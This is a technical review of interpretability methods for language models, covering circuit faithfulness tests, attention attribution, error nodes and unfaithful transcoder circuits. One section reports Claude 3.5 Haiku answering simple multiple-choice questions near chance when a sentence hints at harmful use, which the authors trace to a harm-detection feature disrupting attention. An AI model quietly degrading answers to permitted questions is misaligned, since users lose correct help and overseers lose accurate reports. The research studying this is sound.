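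Drori's clearest result comes from searching for circuits that complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with the right pronoun, here "him". The search used only sentences in which the two people have different genders, where two rules work equally well: choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or choose the opposite of the one that matches the second name. When both people have the same gender, the second rule is always wrong. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it can't rely on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits scored close to zero on the same-gender sentences.

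Normalisation causes part of the trouble. Switching off most nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the last normalisation layer divides by a smaller number and magnifies what is left. A few nodes that contribute a little to the right answer can therefore look as if they supply all of it. When Drori held the denominators at their values from the intact model, the circuits needed many more nodes. Those circuits generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so freezing the denominators is not a complete solution. An attribution graph is computed with the denominators frozen, but in a keep-only test on the original model the researcher has to freeze them separately.

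Drori's results don't refute the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because the models, tasks and ablation methods were different. Drori set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although this took about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on the post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, since averages had usually done so in the commenter's own experiments, but found the evidence that nodes change their behaviour very clear.

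Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a model's errors, a kind of evidence that Drori's circuits lack. The circuit describes how the model counts brackets to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In it, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the circuit is right, an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long list should dilute the average until the model closes a nested list with only one. Both errors occurred in the intact model, and the second also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. These results are separate evidence for the circuit because the search was designed to find circuits that pass a keep-only test, not ones that predict such errors.

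*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) responds to a related weakness, which is that a component can have different functions on different kinds of text. It uses an automated pipeline of language models to try to explain individual weights over the whole training distribution, without a task-specific search.

### Letting an adversary choose the ablation

Another commenter on Drori's post had seen the same problem in work on decomposing a model's weights, and proposed a stricter test. In a large graph, the commenter argued, a search can reach nearly any result with few nodes by ablating important nodes that cancel one another. The remedy is to take away control over the rest of the graph. The researcher chooses the set $C$ to keep, and an adversary then chooses which of the other nodes to ablate and which to leave on, so as to make the loss as high as possible.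 In terms of a behaviour $m$, a good circuit should keep

$$\max_{S \subseteq M \setminus C} \left| m(C \cup S) - m(M) \right|$$

small, where $S$ is the set of nodes that the adversary leaves on.

In the toy graph, an adversary minimises the logit by leaving F2 on and ablating the error node, which gives 1.75. The largest deviation from 2.0 is therefore 0.25, compared with zero in the ordinary test. This test varies the nodes outside the circuit, whereas the stricter criterion of Wang and colleagues removes different parts of the circuit itself.

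An unrestricted adversary could break even a correct circuit by combining many small random effects. The commenter therefore requires the same set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so that the adversary cannot exploit the noise on any single input. The commenter thinks this also removes the need to freeze the denominators. The method comes from work on weights, so it would still need testing on attribution graphs.

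The commenter suspected that recent work on neurons has the same weakness but hadn't checked. The concern seems less serious for the 200 agreement neurons than for Drori's circuits, because Arora and colleagues chose the neurons with the highest attribution scores, without searching for combinations that pass the test. Drori similarly expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because pruning by influence doesn't optimise the final score. Drori would like someone to look for cases where a graph predicts the wrong behaviour on new prompts.

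### Conditions that survive a change of prompt

*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines sufficiency across many versions of a prompt. It looks for the smallest set of units that, when fixed at chosen activations, keeps the output the same while the prompt changes. The set's precision is the share of altered prompts on which the output stays the same.

Their search starts by deleting or replacing words in the prompt and using circuit-tracer to draw an attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B for each version. For every feature, it takes the highest activation across the versions and multiplies it by 6.5. It then goes through the features in order of their average contribution to the output, adding one only if fixing it at that value raises the precision. When precision reaches 90%, it stops adding features and tries removing each feature it added. They compared the results with those from fixing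 the top features of the original graph, using multipliers tuned separately for each number of features.

| Features fixed | Precision, film-review sentiment | Precision, factual completions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 in the graph | 46% | 48% |
| Top 5 in the graph | 41% | 49% |
| Top 10 in the graph | 31% | 50% |
| Found by the search (average of 1.5 and 2.8 features) | 92% | 93% |

The comparison shows that the features with the highest scores in a graph don't necessarily control the output, but it is somewhat uneven. The search continues until it reaches 90% precision, so a result just above that is almost guaranteed, while the top features weren't selected for precision.

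The feature sets are useful for controlling the model. Yu and colleagues used four Chinese prompts to search for features that keep the output in Chinese, then held those features fixed while the model completed English prompts. The model continued in Chinese 89% of the time, compared with 60% when the prompt contained examples and 15% with the top features from the graphs.

As explanations, these sets have the weaknesses of an insertion test at high strength. A feature that simply promotes "Austin" will keep the answer at "Austin" on nearly every version of the Dallas question if it is strong enough, but it explains nothing about Dallas or Texas. Yu and colleagues warn that too high a multiplier reduces the method to finding the output that one unit promotes most, and they chose 6.5 by searching for a good balance between precision and size. But that search favours the strong, direct features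 that cause the problem, and an average of 1.5 features per review suggests that many of the sets contain only one.

High precision is also not always desirable in an explanation. If an edit changes "a good film" to "a bad film", the features that normally determine the model's verdict should change too. Holding them fixed keeps the verdict the same and raises the precision, even though the intact model would correctly have changed its verdict. A more informative test would keep the activations within the range they reach on ordinary text and alter only the parts of the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer.

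## Causes the graph leaves out

Necessity and sufficiency tests cover only the units a researcher chooses to test, usually taken from the attribution graph, so they can miss causes that the graph leaves out. The graph doesn't show why an attention head attended to one token rather than another, and it has no nodes for features that other features have switched off. Whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce appears only as error nodes, and the graph shows what these nodes affect but not what caused them.

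### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". Because attention is held fixed in the graph, it has edges from the "Sally" features at the earlier position straight to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote it. The graph therefore shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text, but not why the model copied that word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

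Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is something of a step backwards, because earlier researchers had already explained the same behaviour, called induction, in two-layer models.

The graph leaves out even more when the model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for its answer, "B", leads back to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers found three features by hand that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter. But the researchers could only guess how the features guided attention.

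An easy test for whether the graph leaves out a feature's effect on attention is to ablate the feature twice, once with attention patterns frozen and once with them free to change. If the results differ a lot, part of the feature's effect comes from changing which tokens the heads attend to, and the graph doesn't show that part.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention. An attention head computes a query vector for the position receiving information and a key vector for each position it could receive information from. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of $n$, the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then turns the scores for all these positions into weights that add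 up to 1.

The method first writes the residual stream at both positions as a sum of sparse autoencoder features:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + r_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j c_j d_j + r_k$$

Here $a_i$ and $c_j$ are the feature activations at the query and key positions, and $d$ is a feature's decoder vector. The remainders $r_q$ and $r_k$ contain the autoencoder's constant bias and its error. Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

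$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i c_j\, d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_k + \sum_j c_j\, r_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + r_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_k\Big)$$

where $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features and shows how much that pair raised or lowered the score. The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the labels of the largest. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out for a similar expansion, the factor $d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j$ depends only on the weights, so it describes how the pair would interact on any text.

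The researcher also has to know which heads carried a given edge. In an ordinary transcoder graph this is very hard to work out, because two features can be many layers apart and each edge adds up all the routes between them. If ten attention layers of 12 heads lie in between, and the signal can pass through one head or none at each layer, there are $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. The attention part of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then a short sum over the heads $h$ of one layer:

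$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(d_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, d_s\right) \alpha_h$$

where $O_h V_h$ is the head's output-value matrix and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight between the two positions. Each term is called a head loading. The price is that these graphs use autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influence through the MLP layers is no longer linear. The researchers also tried two designs that place features on the attention layers' outputs, but errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs.

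### What the pairs explain

For the second "Aunt", the heads with high loadings attend to any name, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only from what these heads read at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. "Sally" acquired those features through an earlier set of heads, in which features for first names at "Sally" match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the word before.

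The experiment required changing between 3 and 10% of the model's heads. With attention frozen in all the others, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so other heads seem to start attending when the main ones stop. The necessity tests had the same backup problem. Here, freezing attention makes a mechanism look less redundant than it is.

On the wartime question, the important attention heads match a "correct answer" feature at the options with a feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question. They also have a weaker, constant tendency to attend to correct answers. Moving the "correct answer" features from option B to A or C supported this account.

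Kamath and colleagues traced how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Whether the question mentions yellow or red, the graph leads back to a similar mixture of features on the word "banana". Those features activate a "plausible properties" feature when the question says yellow and a "discordant statements" feature when it says red, and nothing about the banana features explains the difference.

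The attention heads that carry the edges explain how the model judges whether a colour fits a banana. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' input was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also respond differently to 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23. A graph that adds up all the heads would hide this difference, because it would show similar arrows for opposite judgements.

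### What a score still doesn't explain

The expansion covers one score at a time, but softmax makes each position's share of attention depend on the scores of all the others. Suppose a head's score for "Sally" is 3, with 2 of that coming from one pair of features, and its scores for the only two other words are 1 and 0. "Sally" then gets 84% of the attention. Without the pair, its score is 1 and its share falls to 42%. If instead the pair stays and the word that scored 1 rises to 3, the share of "Sally" falls to 49%, although none of the terms in its own score has changed. The researcher therefore has to look at the scores of other positions too, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important ones.

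The graph also leaves out the effect of token position. Many models rotate their queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position, so attention scores depend on information that is not in the residual stream. When a text mentions several aunts, this information may determine which name the model copies.

There are also many pairs of features. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number by training GPT-2 further until most attention weights are zero. In the retrained model, 90% of the attribution between features could be accounted for with 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads, and the time for one graph fell from hours to minutes. But the result describes the retrained model, so it is of little help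 to someone investigating the original.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a few directions in a head's queries that carry a known kind of information, such as the order of items in a list, instead of using a large dictionary of features. It then projects the query onto these directions. Because the attention score is linear in the query, it is the sum of the contributions from the projections and from the remainder, and the remainder's contribution is the part of the score left unexplained. If the directions overlap, the size of each contribution depends on the order of the projections.

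Anyone can now try a related method on Neuronpedia, which can draw graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for attention (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The research group OpenMOSS developed the method, which replaces the attention layers with sparse units and the MLPs with transcoders. For each attention node, the site lists the query and key features that contributed most to the node's attention pattern.

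### When a harmful purpose changes the answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a behaviour that depends almost entirely on the model's attention patterns. The researchers wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they prefaced each question with a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

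With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give. A model that always picked the wrong answer on purpose would score close to zero, so the result looks more like interference than a consistent strategy.

The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model probably had not come to represent the wrong answer as correct. The attention weights showed that the heads often attended to the wrong option, which ruled out the possibility that they had selected the right answer and a later layer had reversed the choice.

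The interference came from a feature that is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. At the position the head attends from, this feature combines with harm-detection features at the options and lowers the attention score. In a typical head of this kind, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The feature adds a competing signal rather than suppressing the right answer itself, since it hardly interacts with "correct answer" features. The two options end up with similar scores, and the wrong one often scores slightly higher.

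Counteracting this one query-side feature brought accuracy back to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. This is strong evidence that the feature controls the behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes at its normal strength, because Anthropic doesn't report the result of setting it to zero. The key side is less clear, since weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct option didn't reliably restore the answer, perhaps because many layers contribute to the model's assessment of harm. The autoencoder's errors also interact with the query-side feature in ways the researchers haven't worked out.

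An ordinary attribution graph for one of these wrong answers would show the letter "A" passing from the option to the output, much as in the wartime question, but it might not show the harmful purpose. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the added sentence, so the behaviour appeared during later training. Anthropic presents the study as preliminary, and the questions all have the same simple format.

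### Heads with several jobs

Labels such as "answer selection head" come from one kind of prompt, and the same head may do other things elsewhere. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, introduced a tool for viewing what a head does across a large body of text. They used it on a head in Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text, and found three unrelated jobs:

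- from the second part of a year to the first, as in "776" and "1" for 1776
- from the end of a long word to its beginning, as in "ability" and "interpret"
- from one line break to an earlier one, which is the job that researchers already knew about

The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs. Even in the simplest job, the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, although the model splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. The researchers noticed this only when they tried every year, because neither the attention patterns nor the pairs of features had shown it.

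However, none of the texts that most strongly activate the answer selection head are multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it, whether that is a correct option, the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one broad function, but they aren't convinced because they don't yet have a description precise enough to check against new examples.

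A third head shows why looking at the tokens alone can mislead. In sentences that list five cities and wrongly place them all in one country, the head attends from the country's name to the one foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries, the weight mostly stayed well above 0.08, with a median of 0.27.

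Ablating a whole head can remove several functions at once, so changing one feature in what the head reads, as in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, is a much better test of a particular explanation. Before relying on a head's label, a researcher can also look at what the head does on other text. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

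### Features that something else switched off

Leaving out inactive features keeps the graph small, but it assumes that a feature can matter only by being active. Ameisen and colleagues give a counterexample from Haiku. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model's reply is an apology and a statement that it has no record of such a person, whereas the same question about Michael Jordan gets the answer "Basketball".

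The model seems to decline by default. A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active in almost any conversation with a user, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. Features for known people and known answers suppress it. With invented numbers and a threshold of 1.5, the input to a "can't answer" feature might look like this:

| Source of the input | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
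|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a user | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Unfamiliar name | +1.0 | 0 |
| Known answer | 0 | −2.5 |
| Total | 4.0 (on) | 0.5 (off) |

The graph for "Basketball" contains none of the numbers in the last column. It correctly shows Jordan activating features for basketball, but omits half of the explanation, because the model also had to stop itself from declining to answer. If a researcher already suspects a particular inactive feature, the software can add it to the graph as an extra target, but it is hard to choose the right one among tens of millions.

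The best available remedy is to compare two prompts that are as similar as possible, where the behaviour occurs on only one. The researcher lists the features active on only one prompt, adds them to the other prompt's graph, and compares the edges. For the two Michaels, this identifies the "can't answer" features and what suppresses them. Researchers at Anthropic tested this result by activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

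The same circuit suggests how some false answers arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model decline. The circuit is probably real but incomplete. It predicts that activating the "unfamiliar name" features would make the model decline to answer about Jordan, but this didn't happen. Most of the interventions also needed strengths well above the features' normal activations.

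A contrasting pair reveals only the contrast the researcher thought of. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching more openly by switching off each active feature in turn and noting which inactive ones turn on. In the table, removing the "known answer" input raises the total to 3.0, and the "can't answer" feature turns on.

A search for inactive features that a single ablation would activate could return a very long list. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, switched off single features in small Pythia models and looked at the autoencoder one layer later. These autoencoders use TopK, so a small change can push one feature out of the active set and let another in. The active set changed in 74 to 89% of cases, and the features that entered or left accounted for most of the change in activations. Most features that are one ablation away from being active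 may therefore only be close to the cut-off, and a researcher would still have to check which of them affect the answer.

Li's results also show that an ordinary graph poorly predicts the effects of interventions on such autoencoders, because it keeps the original set of active features. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score, whether or not the feature is active, and then reselects the features with the highest scores. On one pair of layers, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

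But the margin graph was worse at predicting how an intervention would change the model's choice of verb form. The features that switch on or off produce a larger jump than the model's actual one, so some of the switching is an artifact of the autoencoder. Rerunning the model was exact, and it was also faster for the numbers of interventions that Li timed. The problem is probably milder with other designs. In an autoencoder without a fixed number of active features, where activations rise smoothly from zero, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

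### What error nodes hide

Error nodes usually account for some of the influence and leave the main paths readable, but on unusual text they can dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with misspellings and random capital letters. The model refused. The graph contains refusal features where the answer begins, but almost every node on the words of the request is an error node. The model evidently recognised the request, but the graph can't show how. A transcoder learns from typical text, so it is likely to do worst on prompts like this one, which particularly interest people who investigate misbehaviour.

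Errors can also hide a crucial step in how the model processes an ordinary prompt. Kamath and colleagues tried to find out how the "correct answer" features recognise 1945. They traced these features back to others for that year and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscured how information from the question reached the option. The method explained why the model attended to the right answer, but not how it identified that answer as right.

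Research on sparse autoencoders gives some idea of what errors contain. According to IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, researchers tried to predict an autoencoder's error from the activation it was reconstructing. A linear function predicted about half of the variance in the error and over 90% of the variation in its size. The predictable half probably consists largely of features that the autoencoder hasn't learned, which a larger one might capture. The other half may be distortion that the autoencoder introduces, in which case there is no hidden concept to find.

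Both halves of the error could still affect the output. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* confirms that a subject-verb agreement circuit in Gemma-2 2B fails completely without the residual stream errors. That doesn't prove the errors contained a step of the grammar. A reader of the post suggested testing which half restores performance. If the unpredictable half does so alone, the errors may only be correcting the autoencoder's distortions. All of this evidence concerns autoencoders. A transcoder's errors could differ because they include mistakes in predicting an MLP layer's output as well as failures to represent its input.

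Better transcoders reduce the problem only slowly. A researcher studying a particular prompt can make more progress by checking how much of each important feature's input comes from errors, and at which tokens and layers. The researcher can then replace the largest error with its value from a matched prompt to test whether it carries the information in question. If the refusal features become less active when the researcher swaps in errors from a harmless request with the same misspellings, the original errors contain the missing step.

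This locates the missing step but doesn't identify it. The researcher could then examine that layer's neurons, since they leave no error, or rewrite the request in plain English and trace that. The plain version will probably give a much more readable graph, but the model may recognise the request in a different way.

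## When the replacement model reaches the answer by a different route

Error nodes mark where a transcoder fails to reproduce an MLP layer's output. But a transcoder can reproduce the output exactly while computing it in a different way, and then the graph has no error node to show the difference. A replacement model is called mechanistically faithful if it takes the same steps as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, so you can't tell from the sorted list which one was used.

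Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated this risk when they moved from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder that has readable features and rebuilds the activations well may be awkward to use, but it won't mislead anyone. A transcoder can be readable and accurate on its training data but still be wrong about how the layer works. The requirement to match the model after every layer, not just at the end, gives some protection. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the list after every operation would probably be the same program.

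Interventions provide a further, partly independent check on the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, an animal that biologists study in place of the one they care about. When researchers swap Texas features for California ones, the features come from the transcoder, but the original model produces the answer "Sacramento". A replacement model that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original. Two small artificial examples show what interventions can miss.

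### A feature for one repeated example

Olah's example is a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so one neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on random lists found almost exactly these features. Olah then made one particular list, $p$, account for 5% of the training data. It has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds

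$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned constants. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. For the list $p$, the product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature is active at 1 and puts a 1 in each of the first three places, which is the right answer. The real network uses three neurons for this list. The transcoder needs only one feature, so the sparsity penalty rewards it for memorising the list. The transcoder's ordinary features for those three places had also shifted so that they stayed off for $p$.

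The real network treats $p$ like any other list. If we change the first number from 1 to 0.5, it returns 0.5, 1 and 1 in the first three places. The memorising feature on its own returns 0.5 in all three. An attribution graph for $p$ would therefore show each output depending on all three inputs, although in the real network each output depends on only one.

Olah found that such features form when the training data repeats an example and the penalty for activity is strong, and that the product of the two determines whether they appear. Language models train on plenty of repeated text, such as licences and famous quotations. A model may well memorise some of it, in which case a memorising feature is correct. But the feature looks the same if only the transcoder memorised the text.

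### Comparing how the outputs respond

The two computations give the same output for $p$ but respond differently to small changes. A layer's Jacobian is the table of these responses, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three places, the Jacobians of the real network and the memorising feature are

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

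Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss, a method called Jacobian matching. Here the difference is 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing the full tables for a language model would be far too expensive, but multiplying both by random vectors $v$ and comparing the results gives the same value on average, up to a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_v \lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\,v - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\,v \rVert^2$$

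In the toy example, this penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three affected places remained slightly distorted.

A transcoder could match the layer's Jacobian spuriously by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but strongly affect the Jacobian. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian contains one large response for the active feature and nine small by-products of the sharing, which a good transcoder should leave out. Olah presents these points as preliminary.

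The same comparison can test an existing transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured the similarity between the two Jacobians in one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means they are proportional. Nearly all the agreement came from features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. The remaining features alone scored about 0.05.

These figures make transcoders look worse than they are. A feature that copies a neuron will match that neuron's part of the Jacobian almost by definition, and if Olah is right about shared neurons, even an ideal transcoder would score below 1. But another result from the same study is harder to dismiss. After a small trained correction, the model's most active neurons reproduced its predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. So part of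 what a transcoder learns improves the reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour.

The study also examined addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which earlier research had traced to 28 neurons in one layer. Ablating the transcoder features that match those neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Other features wrote to the same part of the residual stream, but none had a strong effect. A close match to a neuron is therefore some reason to trust a feature. A feature without a close match may not be spurious, however, since the study also found a "red" feature that combines a few polysemantic neurons into something more readable.

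### Two steps drawn as one

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can go wrong in another way, because its features write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this with a network built by hand to compute

$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b) \;\mathrm{AND}\; (c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d)$$

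Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer compute the XORs:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If only one XOR is true, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0.

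The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and each sets the XOR values and the final answer at once. The other four detect cases where one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding outputs. Together the eight features form a lookup table, and a graph drawn from this CLT has arrows from the inputs straight to the answer and none from the XORs to the answer. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but their second-layer feature took the XOR values as input, as the real neuron does.

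If we set $e$ to 0 in the example, the real network computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0+0+1+0-1) = 0$. The wrong graph has no arrow from $e$ to $i$, so it incorrectly predicts that $i$ will stay at 1.

However, the usual intervention would not expose the mistake. Suppose a researcher uses constrained patching over both layers to ablate the lookup feature for this input. The patch subtracts what the feature writes to each layer, including its contribution to $i$, so $i$ falls to 0 as the graph predicts. The test passes because the researcher has edited the answer directly. A patch that ends at the first layer is more informative because it removes only $e$ and $g$. If $i$ then falls too, the answer must depend on them.

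### Why the shortcut is cheap

A CLT pays for a feature mainly when it is active, and pays little for letting an active feature write to another layer. The sparsity penalty described earlier depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and sixteen have a joint length of 4. With every activation and the constant $c$ set to 1, and leaving out the overall coefficient, the choice looks like this:

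| Way of writing to two layers | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Two active features with one decoder vector each | tanh(1) + tanh(1) = 1.52 |
| One active feature with two decoder vectors | tanh(1.41) = 0.89 |

The single feature incurs a sparsity penalty about 40% smaller. A TopK rule limits only the number of active features, so the second decoder vector doesn't count toward the limit. Nothing in the loss rewards the CLT for keeping a step it doesn't need.

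A lookup table does need many more features as the problem grows. Combining ten XORs in the same way would take 21 neurons in the real network, but 1,024 features in the lookup table for the true cases alone. The researchers accept that such shortcuts may be impossible for many of a language model's computations. The toy example shows that the loss permits skipped steps, but not how common they are.

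### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Ameisen and colleagues had already described a possible case. In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph for the same prompt contains none of this, so it is unfaithful if the original model works this way.

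In the ICML study, researchers looked for more general signs. They trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers then drew graphs for dozens of prompts on Gemma-2-2B, using publicly available transcoders, and added up each layer's positive contributions to the most likely token. Every layer contributed a similar amount with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the total came from the first two layers with the CLT.

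This excess of early features is what skipped steps would produce, but it could also arise because a CLT is meant to represent repeated information only once, at the earliest layer. It isn't an inevitable property of CLTs, since the one that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B-Base has most of its active features in the middle layers. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and sparsity rules were different. The middle-layer features could also still skip later steps.

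The most detailed case concerns the MIT licence, a text that accompanies much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B continues with "sell". The per-layer graph has two main groups of features at "or": one promotes forms of "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. This graph suggests that the model relies largely on general grammar, with a correction from its memory of the licence. In the CLT graph, the researchers found a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that is active on the commas of this particular list. Both receive most of their input from features in the first two layers. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features, so someone who had only the CLT graph would conclude that the model simply looks up the text.

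The verb-list features were also active on 11 of 20 other texts containing such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Multiplying the features by −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling", and produced forms such as "publishing" on a licence the researchers had invented. These experiments show that the features represent something general and can control the form of the verb, but not that the model needs them to recite the licence. Reversing a feature that promotes present-tense verbs would favour other verb forms even if the model didn't need it for the recitation. The researchers concede that the CLT might be right here and that the intermediate step might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

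### What critics of the study said

One reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the toy network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers liked the test but defended a stricter definition of faithfulness, because two methods can agree on every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school do.

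In practice, the two positions are closer than they sound. An ablation puts the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and programs that give the same outputs on every prompt can still give different outputs in that state. The CLT and the toy network have the same outputs on all 16 inputs, but setting $e$ to 0 makes their outputs differ. Anyone who wants to predict the effects of editing a model therefore has a practical reason to care about the steps it uses to reach an answer.

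Another reader asked whether the missing step matters, since a single layer could compute the same expression. The reader also thought the licence case showed only that this CLT had missed one feature. The researcher replied that a CLT is meant to show people how the original model solved the task, and that the loss encourages such omissions. That reply is convincing for the toy network, but for language models the evidence is one detailed case and some indirect measurements. The researchers say they are working on more cases.

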